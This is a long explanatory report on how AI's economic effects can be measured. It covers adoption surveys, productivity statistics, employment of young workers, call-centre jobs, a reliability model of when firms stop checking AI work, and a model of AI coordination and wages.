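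In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes how he and Patrick McKelvey draw a boundary around all AI-related activity and treat what AI produces as the output of a separate "AI economy". In this accounting, the AI economy imports chips and electricity from the human economy. Korinek lists the flow of money, chips, talent and energy into AI among the first symptoms of an economic take-off, and rapid growth among the last, so heavy investment would be a leading indicator of take-off.

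Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly paying for subscriptions. The typical firm had barely increased its capital per worker, unlike in earlier waves of technology. A boom in data centres is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary company benefits from AI.

### How many firms and workers use AI

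Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share was 5% in February 2024 and 18% in December 2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 78% of firms in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia used AI.

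Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as use and which firms answer. Yotzov and colleagues counted any of several technologies, including image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. The most common use was generating text with language models, which only 41% of firms did. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms use AI but 91% of the workers are at a firm that does.

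Adoption figures can change within months and relate directly to AI, so they are useful for tracking its spread as long as the survey questions stay the same. In the UK survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% about nine months later. But a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts a weekly email with AI or the whole company depends on it.

Executives in the four countries used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. US employees who answered similar questions averaged about 1.8 hours. Even if AI doubled what an employee got done in those 1.8 hours, it would add only 4.5% to a 40-hour week's work. This helps explain why few firms notice any effect on their results even though most use AI.

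The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, provides more detail about tasks. It matches conversations with the tasks in different occupations, and separates conversations in which people hand work over to Claude from those in which they work with it. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only one company's customers. Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys of Danish workers, reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), cover the full range of chatbots and include people who use none.

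### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay, so an hour spent with a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it. If someone uses a free chatbot for help with a tax return instead of paying an adviser $200, GDP may fall even though that person is better off.

Economists estimate this missing benefit by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied this method to generative AI and estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion from it in 2024 beyond what they paid, equal to roughly 0.3% of US GDP.

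Researchers can run such a survey as soon as a product has users, and the answers are plainly about AI. But people often demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and few are used to pricing a month without a chatbot. The answers may also overstate the benefit to society. A student might ask for $100 to stop using AI while classmates keep using it, but gladly stop for nothing if the whole class stopped too.

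### Official productivity figures

US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much it would rise in a year at the same pace, so the actual rise in those three months was about 0.9%. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters added only about 1.2% in total.

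The one-year figure is close to the current business cycle's average of 2.2% a year, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March 2026. That cycle began at the end of 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. The total shows no clear acceleration, though AI may be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

Productivity figures come out about five weeks after the quarter ends, but they take much longer to interpret. In March the bureau reduced its count of hours worked in six earlier quarters and left output unchanged, which raised its estimate of average annual productivity growth for the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. A revision of that size could hide an AI effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year. It is also impossible to tell from the total alone whether AI caused a change, because productivity changes when companies buy other machines, low-productivity firms close,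 or demand falls faster than employers cut hours.

### Asking executives about AI's effect

Researchers can use surveys to ask executives directly how AI has affected their firms. According to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, this is the key advantage of the Baslandze survey, because ordinary business results also reflect many other shocks. The drawback is that the executives have to separate the effects of AI from those of other shocks themselves.

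The survey by Yotzov and colleagues used existing panels of executives run by central banks in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany and by a university in Australia. Members of the US and UK panels are unpaid, and staff confirm by telephone that they hold the jobs they claim. These executives' past forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment have closely matched later results.

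The executives chose one of five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%, to describe AI's effect on employment and on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. On average, 89% reported no effect on productivity and more than 90% reported none on employment. Counting each rise or fall of more than 5% as 7.5% and each smaller one as 2.5%, the researchers estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year, and left employment essentially unchanged.

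The estimate could easily be too low. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might not notice, or might round it down to zero. If every firm that reported no effect had actually gained 0.5%, the average would more than double. The survey also leaves out firms that have not opened yet, which might be built around AI from the start. It was done before the release of the much more capable models of 2026.

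The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The expected productivity gain is almost five times the one they reported for the past three years. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. UK firms that foresaw job cuts expected to make about two thirds of them by hiring fewer people. This is a reason to look at hiring before layoffs.

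### Why early investment can hide gains

Firms that adopt a new technology spend time learning to use it, and statisticians rarely count that effort as output. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit of work a year. It assigns ten of them to train colleagues and redesign procedures around AI for a year. The other 90 become 8% more productive, so the company produces 97.2 units, and its measured productivity falls by 2.8% even though the AI works. In the second year all 100 do their normal work and produce 108 units. Measured productivity rises by 11%, more than the true improvement of 8%.

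Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because productivity on a chart dips before it rises. Computers went through a long period like this, and in 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Humlum and Vestergaard found signs of the same kind of effort in Denmark. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent it on other work. Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives reported larger productivity gains than their firms' revenue showed. They think the revenue will probably come later.

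The J-curve can explain any disappointing figure unless we set a date by which the benefits should appear. If firms have finished reorganising by 2029 and productivity still hasn't risen by the 1.4% that executives expected, delayed benefits will be a much weaker explanation.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study that Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first released in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company that serves about one in six US workers, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. They compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations with workers of the same age in less exposed ones.

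Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and a comparison group had grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% by June 2026. Since November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11% in the exposed group and risen by about 10% in the comparison group. For every 100 jobs that each group started with, the exposed group now had 89, which is 19% fewer than the comparison group's 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth that the exposed group missed rather than from job losses.

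Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Layoff figures don't include graduates who never get a first job, so payroll records can reveal the change earlier than announcements of job cuts.

Many economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Fortune lists other explanations, including higher interest rates, too much hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and remote work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but say that blaming AI is a flawed diagnosis.

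Interest rates are a serious alternative explanation for young workers falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, because rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT arrived. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) checked which occupations usually lose jobs when rates rise. The occupations most exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind in both the more and the less rate-sensitive jobs. But the sensitivity estimates cover workers of all ages, and higher rates may hurt beginners more.

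The researchers also compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time. Suppose higher interest rates lead a bank to cut its young analysts and its young branch staff by 10% each. The comparison would show no gap. If the bank instead cuts analysts by 20% and branch staff by 10%, the number of analysts falls 11% relative to branch staff, which the bank's overall troubles can't explain. With this control, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date also fits AI better as a cause, since few employers could have changed their hiring plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

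The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work. The study uses the Anthropic Economic Index to distinguish the two groups. This pattern also counts against a general downturn as the explanation, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would affect only the first group.

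But the August 2026 revision also reported that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the within-firm estimates still had the same direction but depended more on how they set up the calculation. They describe their findings as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but 19% is not a reliable measure of how much.

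Demand for freelance work can change even faster, because clients can stop ordering without laying anyone off. Teutloff and co-authors, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, estimate that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for machine-learning programming by 24%.

### Denmark, where researchers could see who used AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard collected data on actual use in late 2024 by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, teachers and customer support staff. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and jobs.

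The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Suppose chatbot users earned 40,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT and 42,000 two years later, while non-users went from 36,000 to 37,800. Users earned more in both years, but pay rose by 5% in both groups, so the estimated effect of the chatbots is zero. A rise in interest rates that affected both groups equally would also cancel out.

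The estimated effects on earnings and hours were very close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people, lay off more or employ fewer young workers than other workplaces.

Young workers in exposed occupations were doing worse in Denmark too. The decline was no larger at firms that promoted AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that these firms did not drive it. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the American pattern to AI.

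A US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found instead that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). They identified adopters from job advertisements that asked for skills in generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements measure actual use, because a firm can give all its employees a chatbot without advertising for a specialist.

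The Danish and American payroll results may conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records end in December 2024, before capable agents were common, and the American gap kept growing afterwards. The Danish comparison could also miss effects on firms that don't adopt AI. If an accounting firm with AI wins clients from one without it, the second firm may be the one that stops hiring. Workers at the non-adopters also used AI, as about 40% had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. Repeating the Danish comparison with 2026 data would show whether the result still holds.

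Other reviews also find little change in total employment. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites two from June. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment, and the International Labour Organization found that large-scale displacement remained limited. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, also see no big effect on employment yet, and they link this to AI's weakness at coordination.

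### Pay

Wages have moved even less than jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employers had so far adjusted employment more than base pay, although their pay data leave out bonuses and shares. Some economic models predict instead that wages move first.

Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to move to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings. AI may have helped them do jobs they had lacked the expertise for. But people usually change occupation when they find something better, so some of them would have got a rise anyway. Too few of them moved to change the average for all users.

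The Danish study tracks the same people over time, so it avoids the misleading rise in average pay that occurs when low-paid workers lose their jobs. But it misses people who never get hired.

### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first places to show an effect from AI, because chatbots already answer customers. The Straits Times describes a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15% more issues per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. A call centre can use such a gain to answer more calls or employ fewer people.

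*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call center workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

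The Philippines is one of the main centres of the contact-centre industry. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of almost 4%, bringing the total to 1.68 million. These figures come from an industry association that credits AI with helping the business (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*).

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose rich countries have 100 call-centre workers and the Philippines has 50. If employment falls to 90 in the rich countries and rises to 52 in the Philippines, total employment falls by 5.3%, from 150 to 142, while Philippine employment grows by 4%. AI might contribute to both changes. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI helps people work across languages. Companies might therefore automate some calls and send more of the rest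 abroad.

The two counts also differ in coverage, since the Philippine figure includes office services besides call centres and stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio's data run well into 2026. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Philippine job growth was slowing while revenue from services exports was still rising. The Straits Times notes that the wider outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. It warns against blaming AI for the cut, because the old target was ambitious and US politicians are threatening to restrict offshoring.

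Neither count separates AI from other causes. The decline in Revelio's count coincides with the spread of chatbots, but weaker demand or a change in how firms classify support staff could also explain it. Estimating how many people the industry would have employed without AI requires comparing call centres that use it with similar ones that don't. The Philippine industry's 4% growth, for example, might have been faster without AI.

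### The measures compared

The table lists the measures roughly from the fastest to the slowest to reveal a change.

| Measure | How soon it moves | Link to AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment | Before customers use the computers | Direct, but to construction | Reflects expected demand, which may not arrive |
| AI company revenue | Within a quarter | Direct | Neither profit nor the value customers gain |
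| Share of firms and workers using AI | Within months | Direct | Depends on the wording and ignores how much they use it |
| Payment users would need to give AI up | As soon as a product has users | Direct | People find it hard to put a price on going without |
| Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations | Months to two years | Suggestive, from comparisons between occupations | Education and earlier trends explain part of the gap |
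| Call-centre employment | One to two years | Weak | Offshoring and demand also change it |
| Effects reported by executives | One to three years | Direct, but based on their judgement | Small effects may go unnoticed |
| Pay and hours of AI users | Two years or more | Strong where records show who uses AI | Misses effects on competitors and people never hired |
| National labour productivity | Several years | None without other evidence | Revisions and other causes can hide AI's effect |

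## How reliability can bring a sudden change in one firm

Most executives report that AI has not yet changed employment or productivity at their firms, even though AI keeps improving on tests of paid work. In *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, the software engineer Infante offers an explanation. While people still have to check an AI's work, each improvement saves a firm only a little. Once the AI is reliable enough to work unchecked, the firm can stop employing people for that task. The essay is undated but is probably from 2025, because it relies on METR's time-horizon trend, which was first published that year.

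### The translation firm

Infante imagines a firm that translates non-fiction books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator needs 300 hours at $60 an hour, so a book costs $18,000, or $3.60 a sentence. The firm can instead have a machine write a draft at almost no cost and pay someone to compare it with the original. Checking a perfect draft takes 100 hours, or $6,000, and the checker also has to redo every wrong sentence. The firm can also publish the draft unchecked, but each wrong sentence then costs it $50 in expected future business.

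Infante describes these costs in words and charts. The formulas here are a reconstruction from his figures, in which a is the machine's accuracy, the share of sentences it translates correctly:

people only = $18,000

machine plus checking = $6,000 + $18,000 × (1 − a)

machine only = $250,000 × (1 − a)

The $250,000 is what the firm would lose if all 5,000 sentences were wrong.

Checking costs less than translating from scratch once the machine's accuracy, a, is above about 33%, where $18,000 × (1 − a) falls below $12,000. Infante's figure is a little over 35%. At 50% accuracy the firm pays $15,000 and saves a sixth, slightly less than the "20% or so" he gives. Publishing unchecked becomes cheapest when the error rate falls below 6,000 ÷ 232,000, or about 2.6%, which means accuracy of about 97.4%.

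| Accuracy | People only | Machine plus checking | Machine only | Human hours under the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $18,000 | $20,400 | $200,000 | 300 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,180 | $2,500 | 0 |

When accuracy reaches 97.4%, human work drops from 108 hours a book to none, because the firm switches from checking to publishing unchecked. The firm's cost never jumps, since both options cost about $6,470 at that accuracy.

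Suppose the machine starts at 50% accuracy and its error rate halves every year. Human hours per book fall from 250 to 175, then to 138, 119 and 109. The yearly savings shrink from 75 hours to nine, and an observer might well conclude that AI will save little more time in translation. In the fifth year accuracy reaches 98.4% and the remaining 109 hours fall to zero, although the error rate has only halved again, as it did every year before.

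The switch also makes the books worse. Infante assumes that checkers catch every error, whereas a book published unchecked at 97.4% accuracy has about 129 wrong sentences. The firm accepts these errors because the lost business costs no more than the checking did.

### What an error costs

Infante admits that his figure of $50 per error is arbitrary and tests other values. In the reconstruction, if each error costs c dollars, publishing unchecked is cheapest when the error rate is below 6,000 ÷ (5,000c − 18,000).

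| Cost of one published error | Accuracy at which the machine alone becomes cheapest | Wrong sentences per book at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 81.3% | 938 |
| $50 | 97.4% | 129 |
| $500 | 99.76% | 12 |
| $5,000 | 99.976% | About 1 |

If an expensive error becomes ten times as expensive, a firm can tolerate only about a tenth as many. Infante thinks each tenfold cut in errors, such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, takes developers more time and money than the last. Machines could therefore replace translators of hotel listings years before they replace translators of drug leaflets, even if the sentences are equally hard to translate.

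If an error costs less than about $5.40, checking never pays, so the firm goes straight from employing translators to publishing the machine's translations unchecked.

### The gap between best and worst performance

A model's most impressive results are a poor guide to how close it is to working unchecked. Infante calls the most complex task that a model can sometimes do its ceiling, and the simplest task that it sometimes fails its floor. In people the two tend to be fairly close together. Someone who can solve a hard physics problem rarely miscounts the cups on a table, so an employer who has seen a person do the hard task can usually trust them with the easy one, but can't make the same inference about an AI model.

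*Humanity's First Exam* scored 18 models by both lenient and strict standards. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. All five reached 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, but they averaged 86% when they had to be consistent, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model's most lenient and strictest scores differed by 80 percentage points.

These percentages can't go straight into the translation formulas, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. But the strictest score is the most relevant to a firm that wants to stop checking. The firm needs to know which kinds of task it can leave unchecked, and a correct answer to one question helps little if the model may fail the next one like it. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text,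 so a firm that works from photographs or drawings may have to keep checking longer than one that handles only text.

### Driverless taxis

Infante's example is the self-driving car. Several companies had cars that could drive a demonstration route without human help early on, and Waymo's had done so by 2010. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's correspond to the checking stage. They become more useful as the driver has to step in less often, but someone still has to sit in the car and pay attention. About fifteen years after those first drives, Waymo's error rate was low enough to remove the safety monitor from the car.

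Improving the assisted product may not be enough to reach the last stage. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in this view. But if Waymo is right, a firm's AI could get better for years without the firm ever being able to stop checking it.

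By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It still employs remote agents to help the cars, with about 70 on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends an agent a question and can accept or reject the answer. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

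Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A human taxi driver works for the whole ride and for the drive to the next passenger. Waymo has thus removed nearly all of the driver's labour, rather than all of it as the translation model predicts.

The remaining human work isn't shrinking on its own. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, and they need help on those miles too. At February's ratio of cars to agents, the 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly plans to have by the end of 2027 would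 need about 470 agents on duty.

Removing the driver has not yet produced a profit either. Alphabet's division for Waymo and several smaller businesses had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). A robotaxi company has to buy cars and sensors, expand into new cities and pay depot staff to clean and charge the fleet, whereas the translation model assumes the machine costs almost nothing.

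These costs also slow the change. A translation firm could stop checking every book on the same day, but Waymo has to add cars and cities one at a time. Its expansion may already be affecting human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. That comparison over time doesn't show how much of the decline Waymo caused.

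### Complications

Infante expects real tasks to blur the sharp transitions in his charts, because they vary in difficulty. Suppose the firm publishes ten kinds of book in equal numbers, and each year the machine becomes good enough to translate one more kind unchecked. Human hours then fall steadily, by roughly a tenth of the original total each year. Driving also varies in difficulty. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for. In 2026 Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months while it kept giving rides on other roads, so a company can gain the ability to run part of a job unattended and later lose it.

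People make mistakes too, and this changes the result considerably. Suppose checkers miss a fifth of the machine's errors, while translators who start from scratch still make none. At $50 per missed error, checking starts to save money only at about 81% accuracy, up from 33%, and the machine alone becomes cheapest at 96.8%. So the stage in which people and the machine work together starts much later and is much shorter. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a mistake by a human helper. A federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

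Cheaper work can also increase demand. At 90% accuracy, a book takes 130 hours instead of 300 and costs $7,800 instead of $18,000. If the lower price raises orders from 100 books a year to 250, the firm needs 32,500 hours of human work, up from 30,000. Infante points to the compiler, a program that translates readable code into instructions for a computer. It made programmers far more productive, and demand for them grew enormously. Employment in an occupation could therefore rise during the checking stage and collapse afterwards, because extra books add no work for translators once each book takes no human hours.

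The firm itself might close soon after its translators lose their jobs. One reader of Infante's essay expected customers to go straight to Google once the machine could run unattended, because the firm would have nothing special left to sell.

Another AI could do the checking. At 80% accuracy, the translating machine gets 1,000 sentences wrong, and human checking brings the cost of a book to $9,600. A second AI that found and corrected 900 of the errors would leave 100, which would cost $5,000 in lost business. The firm could then stop using people long before the translating machine reached 97.4% accuracy. This works only if the second AI can detect the first one's errors. If both had the same weaknesses and the second corrected only half the errors, the lost business would come to $25,000, and the firm would still want a person to check. Automated checking is still unreliable for some work,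 as the inflated scores from the Remote Labor Index's AI judge show.

A firm may also be slow to act on the arithmetic. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* considers why AI has not replaced workers in software and translation, and puts the messy process of redesigning work around a new technology first among the plausible reasons. This explanation competes with Infante's, because redesigning work would delay the change even at firms where AI is already reliable enough. The firm would also have to measure its error rate precisely. If it checked 500 sentences and found 13 errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.5%, so the firm could not tell whether it was above or below the 2.6% threshold.

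### Infante's guess about timing

Infante thought that many industries were near the first crossing, where AI starts to save time overall. He guessed that within five years, or by about 2030 if he wrote in 2025, AI's impact in many fields would be substantial and visible in headline statistics, barring a shock such as a war or a major recession.

The evidence so far fits Infante's account of the checking stage but doesn't confirm that a leap will follow. Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) takes the tiny effects that executives report as a sign that Solow's paradox about computers is "alive and well". In Infante's model, small past effects are a poor guide to the next two years, because the translation firm's savings were smallest just before it stopped needing people. But effects would also be small if AI never became reliable enough to use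 unchecked. Error rates, and the share of AI's work that firms release unchecked, would distinguish the two cases earlier than employment figures could.

Infante cites what he calls "an extrapolation of an extrapolation", in which AI reaches 99% reliability by the early to mid-2030s on a large fraction of tasks that take a person several hours. It assumed that the time horizon doubles about twice a year. METR's latest estimate has it doubling nearly twice as fast, so the date may be too late for self-contained software tasks. It may still be about right for work inside companies, where agents do much worse than on METR's tests.

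Infante guesses that the whole AI revolution might take 15 years, compared with about 60 for computers and 150 for the industrial revolution. He has little confidence in the 15-year figure and would not be shocked by 10 years or 30.

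## How coordination between AI agents could change whole industries

Infante's translators keep their jobs until their own firm stops checking the machine's work. In a competitive industry, they could also lose them because an AI-run firm sells translations for less. *Organizing Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, models this kind of competition to explain why large gains in AI skill have changed the economy so little. Most benchmarks compare an AI with one person, but in a market AI has to compete with firms, which combine people who are good at different things. AI agents still work together poorly, so a model that outperforms most individuals can lose to an ordinary company.

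### Skill and coordination

The paper's main example is an economy of 14 people who make a product that needs both coding and writing. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing. Six are writers, with the reverse. Two are coordinators, with a skill of 1 in both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

Competence here is the harmonic mean of coding and writing skill, which stays close to the lower of the two scores. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing therefore has a competence of only 1.8 when working alone. A team with equal numbers of these coders and writers with the reverse scores averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5, although nobody in it has learned anything new. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Copies of a single AI model can't achieve it, because they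 all have the same weaknesses.

*0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the researchers also tested 100 people in six fields. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

Each person also has a score for coordination, which measures how well they work with others. It determines how large a firm can usefully become. In a larger firm people can divide the work more finely, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose details when they hand work over. If a firm has m workers with an average coordination of c, then:

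output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which grows quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The third is the cost of coordinating, which keeps growing with the firm as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is therefore highest at one particular size:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination value of 0.75, which gives a best group size of six. The best size rises to about 17 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99, and has no limit at 1 or above. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. In this model, the reason is that people's coordination is below 1. Greater competence raises output per worker but doesn't change the best group size.

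If one unit is the cost of running one copy of the AI, a coder working alone produces 3.6 units, and six coders in one firm produce 5.0 each. Three coders and three writers together produce 13.8 each. The coordinators would score lowest on any test of individual skill, but their coordination is 0.97, so adding one to each team makes everyone else more productive. Coordinators then earn 2.41 units, while coders and writers earn 4.15, so a coder costs about as much as four copies of the AI.

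### Four stages of AI

Firms can then run as many copies of an AI as they like. They can serve a market too large for people alone to supply, or a niche that never buys more than 200 units. The table gives the paper's results for one example of each stage. The specialists are the coders and writers.

| Stage | AI's skill in each task | AI's coordination | Production in the large market | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | People in work |
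|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | Human firms of seven | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | Mostly AI firms of about seven copies | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | AI firms of about seven copies, some with a human coordinator | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant AI firm | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | One giant AI firm | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

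**Minimal AGI** in this example matches the average person working alone. Each copy produces 4.9 units, far fewer than a member of a mixed human team, so nobody loses a job. But firms keep adding copies until the price of the product falls from 0.30 to about 0.20, an AI firm's cost of making it. Specialists' pay drops by 30% and coordinators' by 46%.

**Supercompetent AI** is better than every person at both tasks but coordinates no better than before. Each copy now produces 35 units, so the price falls to about 0.03. The specialists retreat to the niche market. The coordinators, who have the lowest test scores, join AI firms and are now the best paid, because the copies are so productive that even a small improvement in coordination is valuable.

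A specialist's pay has fallen by more than 90%, from 4.15 to 0.39, but so has the price of what the industry makes. Specialists can still buy about 14 units of the product with their pay, but much less of anything that AI hasn't made cheaper, which might include housing.

**Supercooperative AI** has only average skills, but its coordination is above 1, so a larger firm always produces more per copy. One giant AI firm takes over the large market. About half of the coordinators' work disappears, because AI no longer needs people to organise it. Specialists survive in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm to benefit fully from its size.

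**Artificial superintelligence** combines both advantages. The coordinators lose their jobs, but all 12 specialists still work in the niche market for about a quarter of what an AI copy costs. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes an economy near the threshold. They don't consider what happens to jobs if the AI improves further.

### Why pay can fall before jobs disappear

People in the example keep their jobs largely because they accept low pay. Their alternative to working in the industry is worth only 0.25, so pay can fall a long way before anyone leaves. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result about pay without modelling firms. In his account, long-run wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce people's work.

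Alex Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. But so far, US payroll data on young workers show employment changing more than base pay. Pay adjusts freely in his model, whereas real employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries.

Imas and colleagues study job losses by raising the value of people's alternative so that it equals 1, the cost of an AI copy. They then follow two paths.

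On the first path, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill in both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. People and AI work in the same niche firm, which gradually replaces its specialists. The firm employs 4.6 specialists when the AI's skill is 3, 2.4 at 3.15 and none at about 3.3.

On the second path, the AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. Just before the change, people and AI work in separate firms. A human team produces 13.78 units per worker. By the paper's formula, an AI firm produces 13.71 units per copy when its coordination is 0.85 and 14.05 when it is 0.86. A person and a copy cost the same, so the human firms are slightly cheaper at 0.85 and slightly more expensive at 0.86. This 2.5% rise in AI output puts all 12 specialists out of work. Their pay falls from 1.14 to 1 beforehand, which gives some warning. If the specialists were willing to work for as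 little as 0.25, they could keep their jobs at a wage of about 0.98.

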